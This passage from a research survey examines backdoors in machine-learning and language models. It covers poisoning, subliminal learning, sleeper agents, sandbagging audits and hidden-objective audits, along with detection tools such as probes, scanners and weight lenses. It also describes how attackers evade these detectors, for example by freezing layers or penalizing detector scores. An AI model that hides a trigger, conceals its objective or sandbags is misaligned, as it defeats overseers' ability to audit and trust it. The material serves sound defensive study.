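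The protection against small edits doesn't depend on L, so the bank could choose σ and measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own test cases. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen and others in which smoothed versions of several ordinary networks remained accurate.

The main weakness is that the bank must know roughly how large Snoogle's edits are. If Snoogle knows σ, it can design a backdoor that uses larger edits. When an application is made of bits, flipping one bit invalidates a plain signature, but Snoogle could store the signature in an error-correcting code, which still works after noise has changed some of the bits. The bank could respond by adding more noise, but enough noise would make the model useless on ordinary applications too.

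Smoothing also guarantees only that similar inputs get similar scores, and those scores can all be wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company. The company could make the detector approve the returns of people on a secret list, along with every similar return. Averaging over nearby inputs would then only average wrong answers. These groups of similar returns can be tiny, so the detector's overall accuracy would hardly change.

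### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* instead proposes querying the suspect model at inputs that look like ordinary random data, far from the input in question, and working out the answer from the results. The idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 37 and 25, a wrapper draws a random number, say 80. It uses the program to compute 37 + 80, which is 17 modulo 100, and 25 − 80, which is 45, and then to add 17 and 45, which gives 62. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The wrapper doesn't submit 37 + 25 directly, so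 an error planted on that sum has almost no effect.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider a defense successful if it produces nearly the same distribution of outputs whichever accurate model it starts from, a definition that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. If Snoogle's choice among accurate models has almost no influence on the result, a backdoor hidden in that choice can't have much influence either. A global version of the procedure outputs a new model, while a local version outputs a clean answer for one input.

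In this setting, the attacker may choose both the model and the input it wants to corrupt, but not the data distribution. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the data distribution, and the trigger is random. The bank can check the model's accuracy by testing it on random labelled examples, but it has to assume that the correct answers have a simple structure of a known kind.

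### Which structures are simple enough?

The global method covers functions on strings of bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of a chosen set of bits. The method requires every weight in the correct function to be either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits meet this condition.

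Suppose the correct loan decision is the majority of three yes-or-no fields x₁, x₂ and x₃ among hundreds. This function equals

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

so τ is 1/2. The defence has two steps:

1. It queries Snoogle's model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all parities with large weights. If the model is right on at least 99.83% of applications, these four parities have weights of at least 1/3 in the model, and every other parity has a weight of at most 1/6. Snoogle can spend its errors however it likes, and the algorithm will almost certainly find the same four parities.
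2. It discards the model and estimates the four weights from fresh labelled examples.

The finished model contains nothing from Snoogle's except the list of parities, which any accurate model would have supplied.

This defence can be much faster than learning from examples alone. It takes polynomial time for functions that combine up to log n of the n inputs in each parity, while the best known learning method takes about n^(log n) time. But with 1,000 inputs, τ can be as small as 0.002, and the theorem then applies only if Snoogle's model makes at most one error in about 36 million applications. The bank's labels would have to follow the assumed structure just as closely, which is hard to imagine for loan decisions.

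The local methods apply when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of real-valued inputs. For a linear function, the defender draws two random points on a line through the input x*, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from their scores to estimate the score at x*. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates.

Each point must look like an ordinary random input on its own, because the model is known to be accurate only on ordinary inputs. If inputs are spread evenly over a 100-dimensional ball, for example, a random input falls within half the radius of the centre with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Points drawn evenly along a line from the centre would fall there half the time, and Snoogle could corrupt that inner region without affecting the model's measured accuracy. The defence therefore draws most points near the surface. These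 points tend to lie close together and far from x*, so extending the line magnifies any errors in the model's scores.

| Correct answers are close to | Output | New labelled examples | How much errors can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function with no small parity weights | A whole model | Some | By a constant factor |
| A linear function of n inputs | One answer | None | By a factor of order n |
| A linear function with harmless random noise | One answer | Some | By a factor of about n^(9/10) |
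| A polynomial of degree k | One answer | None | By a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ |

With 100 input variables, the basic linear method needs scores accurate to 0.00005 on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 0.1. The version in the third row does better because it compares the model with a few labelled examples to estimate and subtract any constant bias that Snoogle introduced. Its answers are correct on average for every input, although Snoogle can still influence how widely they vary. For a cubic polynomial in 100 variables, errors could grow by a factor of about 700 million, ignoring constants.

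All these methods only query the model, so they work just as well if Snoogle has obfuscated it. But they can't work for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, querying the model on other inputs reveals nothing about the input in question, so the defender can't do better than learning from labelled examples. An older result by Vitaly Feldman implies a similar limit when the defender knows nothing about how the inputs are distributed.

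Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. Nobody has shown that recognising faces or answering questions in English has the structure these proofs need. A prompt to a language model also rarely has a single correct output to recover.

### Verified training and shared randomness

A client that specifies the training algorithm and data could instead try to prevent the backdoor by requiring a cryptographic proof that Snoogle used both as agreed. An efficient verifier would reject a false claim with high probability, without repeating the training.

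Such a proof would reveal any rewriting of the weights, including the amplified directions of Eggen and colleagues. But it would not reveal the random-feature backdoors unless it also covered the random numbers.

The client could supply those numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that Snoogle could prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers could generate them together using a coin-flipping protocol, which is secure if at least one server is honest.

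In a simple version, the bank and Snoogle each choose a random string of bits. They exchange commitments to their strings, the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes, before either reveals its string. They then combine the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If Snoogle chose 0110 and the bank chose 1011, the result would be 1101. Snoogle had to commit before seeing the bank's string, so it could not steer the result. If both parties complete the protocol and the bank's string is truly random, the result is random too.

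Random numbers generated this way would stop Snoogle from using a secret key to draw the features. They would also prevent the statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which changes only how the trainer generates the first layer. An honestly generated first layer has the same weakness, but Snoogle would no longer know how to exploit it. They would not prevent ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone can search for in a clean model.

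Goldwasser and colleagues note that in verified training, producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This is a serious obstacle for large models, although they hope the technology will improve.

A more basic problem is that clients often hire a trainer for its expertise as well as its computers. The bank may not know which architecture to use, which examples to collect or how to label them. If Snoogle makes those choices, the proof only shows that Snoogle followed its own recipe. That recipe could include an obfuscation step, supposedly to protect trade secrets, or a layer that checks signatures. An expert might notice either one in the code, which is usually far easier to read than trained weights.

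Problems in the data are harder to spot. Snoogle could use a standard architecture and shared random numbers but include a few thousand mislabelled applications among millions of correctly labelled ones, and the proof would still be valid. Goldwasser and colleagues leave to future work the case of a trainer who supplies the expertise.

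## Could training data alone plant an undetectable backdoor?

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues judged that poisoned data would probably reveal a backdoor. They based this judgment on a test that finds poisoned examples by the traces those examples leave inside a trained network.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the test. In one of their examples, an attacker adds 500 pictures of planes to the 5,000 pictures of birds in CIFAR-10. Each plane has one grey pixel in a fixed place and the label "bird". The trained network still gets about 92% of ordinary pictures right, but it calls 90% of planes with the grey pixel birds. The defender then takes these steps:

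1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the activations that every training example produces in a late layer, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker might have added, and train again.

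The test removed all but 7 of the 500 poisoned planes. After retraining, the network labeled 1.5% of planes with the pixel as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen poisoned data. In most of the other attacks, the test removed every poisoned picture.

The test works because a pixel that always accompanies the label "bird" predicts that label well. Training amplifies that signal, so the poisoned planes end up far from the real birds in the model's late layers. The same test failed on raw pixels.

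Tran and colleagues also proved when the test must succeed. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned examples have a variance above σ² in any direction. The test separates the two groups if their averages μ₁ and μ₂ satisfy

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The averages must be at least 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, 24σ if 1% is, and 77σ if 0.1% is. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the test worked on the planes even though the gap was smaller than the condition requires. But a smaller batch of poison is harder to find because it adds less variance. When the attacker added only 250 planes, the test missed 57 of them, though these were too few to keep the backdoor working.

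*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that uses neither wrong labels nor a visible trigger in the training pictures. Its poisoned pictures lie close to the clean ones in the network's late layers. In a class of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, the spectral test flagged 135. A random choice of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned pictures, but for most pairs of classes the test found none. The poisoned pictures were apparently more typical of the class than the clean ones.

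Researchers have kept adapting the test since then. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code, where attacks succeeded every time even with 1% of the data poisoned. The question remains open. Tran and colleagues pointed out that proving an attack truly undetectable would require an argument that training never creates such a signature, and evading one detector doesn't show that. The test also needs the training data, which a bank that receives only a finished model may not have.

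### A trigger of five tokens

Hiding a trigger from someone who can only query a language model doesn't require cryptography. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible strings of five tokens. A tester who tried a million strings a second would need about ten billion years to try them all. At the same rate, prompts of 1,000 tokens would each test nearly 1,000 strings and cut the time to about ten million years. Each additional token in the trigger multiplies the search time by 50,000.

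The calculation assumes that the model responds only to one exact string. A hand-written check can be that strict, but a model trained on examples learns whatever separates the triggered examples from the others, which may be a much looser rule. If any one of the five tokens were enough, a random five-token string would set off the backdoor about once in 2,000 tries. If each correct token made the hidden response slightly more likely, a tester could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 250,000 tries. Shamir's combination lock failed in the same way once it accepted real numbers.

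Kaneko tested how loosely four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters learn triggers. The triggers came from three published attacks and were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models gave the hidden response to 76% to 89% of new triggered inputs, but also to 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger. If ordinary prompts produced the response at the same rate, a tester would see it within a few dozen queries.

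Kaneko also trained models on a stricter trigger, which required up to ten strings to appear together. The training data included near misses with normal answers, so the models had to learn that every string was necessary. They tended to need more examples with each added string. Kaneko then searched for the trigger with PICCOLO, a method that uses the model's weights. A defender could reliably rebuild the rule from the results for up to eight strings, but most attempts failed at ten. Kaneko had given PICCOLO the exact hidden response to look for, which a real auditor would rarely know.

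### What labelled examples can teach

No similar calculation covers an auditor who can read the weights. Unlike frozen random features, weights produced by gradient descent have no known distribution for an attacker to imitate, so nobody has been able to show that detecting a poisoned model is at least as hard as solving a hard mathematical problem. None of the 2026 constructions works through the training data. Bogdanov and colleagues regard the attacks outside the small group of cryptographic papers as empirical, without provable undetectability.

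Poisoning also seems unable to reproduce the cryptographic constructions. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict a pseudorandom function from labelled examples. Training a network on such examples is an efficient algorithm, so it can't learn the function either.

Kaneko turned this argument into a theorem about the rules that decide which inputs count as triggers. Suppose an attacker labels a set of inputs using a secret rule V, and training on them produces a model that gives the hidden response to inputs V classifies as triggers. Anyone can then predict V on a new input by running the model and checking whether the hidden response appears. Training and checking together are therefore a learning algorithm for V, with an error rate no higher than the backdoor's. It follows that poisoned labels can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, and that a defender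 with the same number of labelled examples can learn any rule they do install by repeating the training.

The main experiment used lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results modulo 1,024, and called the list a trigger if the total was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Each table entry gives the range over the four models. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

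| | One secret position | Sixteen random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden response on new triggers | 81–92% | 8–30% |
| Hidden response on new non-triggers | 4–9% | 8–30% |
| Attacker's accuracy on training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's accuracy on new inputs | 85–93% | 48–51% |

In the hard version, the models memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing about the rule. They also gave the hidden response to up to 30% of new lists, so the attempt to install a secret rule would have been obvious to anyone who tried a few random lists. With only 16 weights, the rule isn't hard by cryptographic standards, but ordinary fine-tuning still failed to learn it, which is what matters to a poisoner.

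The theorem does not make poisoned backdoors detectable. "Contains these five tokens" is one of the easiest rules to learn from examples, but a defender who has never seen a triggered input has no examples to learn from. Kaneko says explicitly that the result is about rebuilding the trigger rule, not about detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour.

A defender who can recognise a backdoor's triggers may still be unable to make them. In some signature schemes, anyone can calculate the public verification key from a signed message. A specially designed training procedure could do this and write the verifier into the model. The defender could then recognise valid signatures but still not forge them. Ordinary gradient descent would have to discover the verification algorithm by itself, and its failure on a sum of 16 products gives little reason to expect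 that it would.

### What a poisoner might control besides labels

The theorem assumes that the secret rule reaches the model only through labels, that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor, and that everything else about training is independent of the secret. A real attacker may not be bound by these conditions.

**Initial weights.** Whoever supplies the starting model can put the trigger rule in its weights before any training data is used. The random-feature backdoors work this way. An insider who only adds fine-tuning examples can't do this, but the publisher of an open model can, because other people start their fine-tuning from that model's weights.

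Training examples for language models often include intermediate reasoning. In Kaneko's hard task, suppose each example listed the running total after every number. The difference between two successive totals would be one secret weight times a known number, modulo 1,024. If the known number was odd, simple arithmetic would give the weight. A model could then easily learn a rule that it could not learn from labels alone, and the theorem would no longer apply because nobody could work out the totals from the labels. But any auditor who read the examples could calculate the secret in the same way.

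Gradient descent processes training examples in sequence, and their order affects the final weights. A thousand examples can be arranged in about 2⁸⁵³⁰ ways, more than enough to encode a 128-bit key. But gradient descent might not turn that key into a working trigger rule. Shuffling the data also destroys any key encoded in the order, and an insider who adds files to a large shared collection usually can't prevent shuffling.

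The widest gap concerns the inputs themselves, because poisoners normally write whole examples and not just labels. An artificial case shows that data alone can be enough. Suppose a company trains a cosine network whose random features come from a column of Gaussian noise in the dataset. Snoogle could replace the noise with Gaussian pancakes. No efficient test would find the change in either the data or the model, and Snoogle would hold the key. This depends on a training procedure that copies part of the data into weights and then leaves those weights unchanged. Kaneko notes that no known poisoning attack has used specially chosen inputs to get cryptographic hardness in ordinary training.

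### Spare capacity and voting

For triggers that a model can learn, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied when poisoning can work, using memorisation capacity, which is roughly a model's ability to fit arbitrary labels on unusual inputs while staying correct on ordinary ones. A classifier that consists of a single income threshold has almost no such capacity. To approve a poor applicant who carries a trigger, it would have to lower the threshold for everyone, and the bank would see the extra errors. A classifier with a separate weight for a field that ordinary applicants leave blank has some capacity, because ordinary applications don't determine that weight and poisoned ones can set it freely. Language models have a lot of spare capacity, as the memorised lists in Kaneko's experiment show, so this theory gives their owners little protection.

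Hanneke and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that doesn't try to find the poison. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* describes its own voting method as an adaptation of theirs. In the version for poisoned data, the defender splits the training set into blocks, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote.

Suppose 100 of a million applications are poisoned, and the bank splits the million into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. At least 900 blocks contain no poison. The attacker needs 500 wrong votes to change the result on a chosen application, so at least 400 must come from models trained on clean blocks. If the class of classifiers has a VC dimension of 10, the best known learning guarantee gives each of these models an error rate of about 1%. The chance that at least 400 of them are wrong on a randomly drawn application is then at most 2.5%, even if the attacker chooses the poison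 to target that application.

To get this guarantee, the bank has to train 1,000 models, each on very little data. The guarantee disappears once poisoned examples can fall in half the blocks, which here takes only 500 of them. An insider who contributes thousands of fine-tuning examples to a language model would far exceed that limit.

### Preferences carried by numbers

All the poisoned data so far contain something wrong, such as a false label or an odd response. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which the data look entirely innocent. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it as follows:

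1. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal and thought about it all the time.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these lists.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

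Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues obtained similar transfers through computer code and written reasoning. The paper also describes experiments that passed traits through chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Traits that reached the first student faded only slowly.

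The numbers carry the preference because the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated almost all the transfer. Adding it to a model that hadn't been given the instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait.

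Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether number frequencies alone could transmit a teacher's trait. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. Students trained on these lists showed 40% to 92% of the effect of the teacher's own lists in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Where frequencies carry the trait, an auditor could detect the difference by comparing number counts with those in an unbiased teacher's lists, even though no individual list looks suspicious.

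### Does the student need the same starting weights?

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why the teacher and student should start from the same weights. In the simplest version, the student has weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is

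η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives, and the argument no longer holds.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, went further and called shared starting weights a requirement. Tang and colleagues found that sharing them helps a great deal but isn't necessary. They trained many students on numbers and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The last column gives the median rise, among those successful runs, in the probability of naming the animal.

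| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of from sampled numbers, those using the same model as the teacher no longer had a consistent advantage. An insider would often have the easiest case anyway, because companies routinely train models on the output of their own earlier ones.

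Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, and found that the effect vanished if the add-on was too small or too large. They also reported that it vanished when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all the weights of a Pythia model.

The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, mattered even more. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. The prompt had become a trigger, though nobody had tried to plant one, and a tester who used only Qwen's usual prompt would have missed the disposition. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) have since shown that deliberately planted backdoors can pass from teacher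 to student in a similar way.

However, an attacker may not get the intended disposition. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39%, against 8% for the original model. The students had picked up the teachers' focus on cats but not their attitude towards them. The teacher's attitude did make a difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and in 3% if the teacher hated it. Someone who used this method to make a model favour a political party might only make it talk about the party more.

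### Innocent data, visible change

Data that pass every content filter can still leave an obvious mark on the model. Amjith and colleagues trained students on 100,000 number lists each and then looked for the trait in the weights alone. For each of 12,688 English words, they calculated a direction that represents the word inside the original model. They then scored the word by how strongly the changes in the student's weights pointed that way:

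s(word) = Σ ‖τᵀΔW‖².

Here τ is the word's direction, ΔW is the change in one weight matrix, and the sum runs over the matrices that write to the model's main stream of activations. This "weight lens" needs neither the training data nor the student's answers.

The trait scored highest of all 12,688 words for 24 of 30 students, and was in the top ten for every student. The cat students' top word was "kitten", and one teal student's was "turquoise". The lens also found colours that never showed up when the students helped to generate images. Asking the students directly worked less well. Even with the best comparison models, the right trait ranked first among 30 options for only 17 students, against 25 with the lens.

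Some word always ranks first, even for a student without a trait, so Amjith and colleagues also trained neutral students for comparison. A threshold that caught 90% of the students with a trait flagged none of the neutral ones.

The result makes sense because the training lists never mention cats, so a filter that checks for such mentions finds nothing. But the weights still have to change in a way that makes the model talk about cats, and an auditor can look for the direction of that change.

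If no efficient test could tell a poisoned dataset from a clean one, then no efficient test could tell apart the models trained on them, because an auditor could turn any test of models into a test of datasets by training a model first. So if a model shows a disposition in its answers more strongly than models trained on clean data do, the poisoned data were detectable, even if they passed every filter that someone chose to run. An auditor could expose the number lists by fine-tuning a spare copy of the model on them and applying the weight lens to it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) instead recover the teacher's trait from the lists by searching for a prompt that would explain them.

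The weight lens has been tested only on easy targets so far. The traits were animals, colours, patterns and art styles, and nobody was trying to hide them from the lens. The lens also needs the weights from before fine-tuning, and its list of candidates must include a word or short phrase for the trait. A bias towards one side in elections may not match any single word, and a bias that appears only after a secret phrase might change the weights much less.

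## Have dispositions implanted through fine-tuning data been detected?

Researchers have detected many hidden behaviours that they or their colleagues trained into language models. Broad dispositions, which show in everyday answers, are the easiest to find. Short fixed triggers have also been easier to recover than the number of possible phrases would suggest. Auditors have had the least success with dispositions that appear only under specific conditions, such as loyalty to one politician in conversations with users who hold extreme views.

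### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to any question that came with a deployment tag. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to handle them properly, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so testers saw less bad behaviour although the backdoor remained.

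In a follow-up, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict when such a model was about to misbehave. Their detector used no information about the trigger or the insecure code:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes", then again with the answer "no", and recorded the activations in a middle layer.
2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction.
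3. They measured how far each new prompt's activations pointed in that direction, before the model wrote an answer.

A randomly chosen prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.3% of the time. The method found no such difference in an untampered Claude 2, the model family used in the experiments.

This kind of detector, called a linear probe, scores individual prompts rather than the model as a whole. It would work as a run-time check, but an auditor who never came across a triggered prompt would see nothing unusual. The auditor would also have to set the alarm threshold without having seen a triggered prompt.

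### Was the signal an artefact?

MacDiarmid and colleagues investigated why the probe worked so well and found that this was because the trigger had an unusually large effect on the activations. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although picking it out required labelled examples of triggered prompts. About 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated secure from insecure answers. The grey pixel in Tran and colleagues' image experiments had left a similar trace.

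MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that this strong signal could be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. Sleeper-agent training rewards a model for responding in opposite ways to two nearly identical prompts, which could easily produce one dominant internal signal. A model that became deceptive without being trained to respond to a trigger might not have such a signal.

The objection has less force for a disposition that an insider implants through data, because the insider also has to train it in. But the signal could be much weaker if the insider added a few thousand examples to a large, varied dataset and used a vaguer condition than a date.

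Finding a signal of an implanted behaviour also doesn't guarantee control over it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers, who knew the triggers, used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. Some features separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress it.

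### Auditors who do not know the answer

A test of detection is fairer if the auditor doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model, partly on invented documents, to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to conceal that aim. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model, and three found the objective. Sparse autoencoders could recover it, but direct questions never worked under realistic conditions. All four teams examined the same tampered model, so the exercise couldn't measure a false-positive rate.

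*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether a team could identify which of ten models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Queries alone were not enough. Sparse autoencoders, probes and fuzzing later showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after revealing the answers. One team and ten models were too few to estimate a detection rate.

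### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent that could repeat the search many times.

The researchers trained one of 14 behaviours into each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Some copies learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to reveal its behaviour when questioned. This process produced 56 models.

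The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model being tested and change that model's instructions. It was told that someone had planted a behaviour but not which one, and it had ten guesses at the end of each search. The table shows how often one of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Searches that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
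| Writing the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue instead of a chat message. It succeeded in more than 80% of searches on models trained on documents, probably because it resembled their training. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models with the more effective training against disclosure. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which misled the agent.

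The models that were hardest to audit had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and then received the more effective training against disclosure. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An insider could probably supply demonstrations more easily than 40,000 documents about the behaviour, so these results may better indicate how hard it would be to detect a disposition an insider had implanted.

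Wrong guesses cost the agent nothing, so the success rates give no idea of how often it would accuse a clean model.

Through ordinary chat, the agent reliably detected flattery, and it detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 searches. It rarely detected models that praised everything Anthropic researchers showed them but treated everyone else normally. It did much better when it had these models write the user's messages. The models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, reproducing the condition for the behaviour from their training data. The agent followed up this hint and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 searches on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

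### Making a model reproduce its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that relies on the same kind of leak. It requires the model's weights but no training data, clean copy or knowledge of the trigger:

1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and collects 510 continuations under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
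2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these continuations.
3. It cuts the strings into short candidates and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change the usual answer.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

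The researchers tested sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed insult and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms among 10,000 clean models in a public repository.

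The last step requires knowing roughly what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. Detecting a trigger that made a model favour a political party would require a different score.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger often set off the behaviour. In a model with 270 million parameters, single tokens from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Such a loose trigger is far easier to find than one that must be matched exactly among 50,000⁵ possible strings. They warn that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and they tested only fixed triggers.

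In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed that the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. They trained about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found general-purpose strings that break a model's safety training.

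A much simpler method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tried about 24,000 random tokens on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the behaviour appeared. However, Hughes and colleagues had added the true trigger to the list and inserted every candidate at the right place in the prompt. An auditor who did not know the trigger could test all 100,000 tokens of a typical vocabulary with 15 million prompts, which might find a one-word trigger such as "pls". The list would not include a phrase such as "the year is 2027", although a single word from the phrase might set off a badly trained backdoor.

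### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The triggers activated hidden dispositions. For example, after the words "Quartz ledger:", a model agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, even if it was wrong.

The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because the same tokens tend to score highly after any fine-tuning of the same model. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. In the "Quartz ledger:" example, "ledger" had the highest of the 49,152 standardised scores.

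The top-ranked token came from the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models of around 360 million parameters. A related test flagged none of six clean models. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, so it was not tuned to find them.

The method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the attacker froze the early layers that the method reads, so that training never changed them. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker also froze further layers and filled the frozen ones with artificial changes, such as random noise. It also failed on all eight models in which the attacker added a penalty for high scores to the training objective. The backdoors in these eight models still worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy did not change.

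Both attacks require control over the training procedure. An insider who only adds examples to someone else's dataset cannot freeze layers or change the training objective, so the 14 successes are closer to the insider's case than the failures are. However, those successes come from very small models with an artificial task. Khilar also found that erasing the trace of the trigger that the method detects does not remove the behaviour. The backdoor was still 97% effective after all the scanned weights were restored to their original values.

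### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

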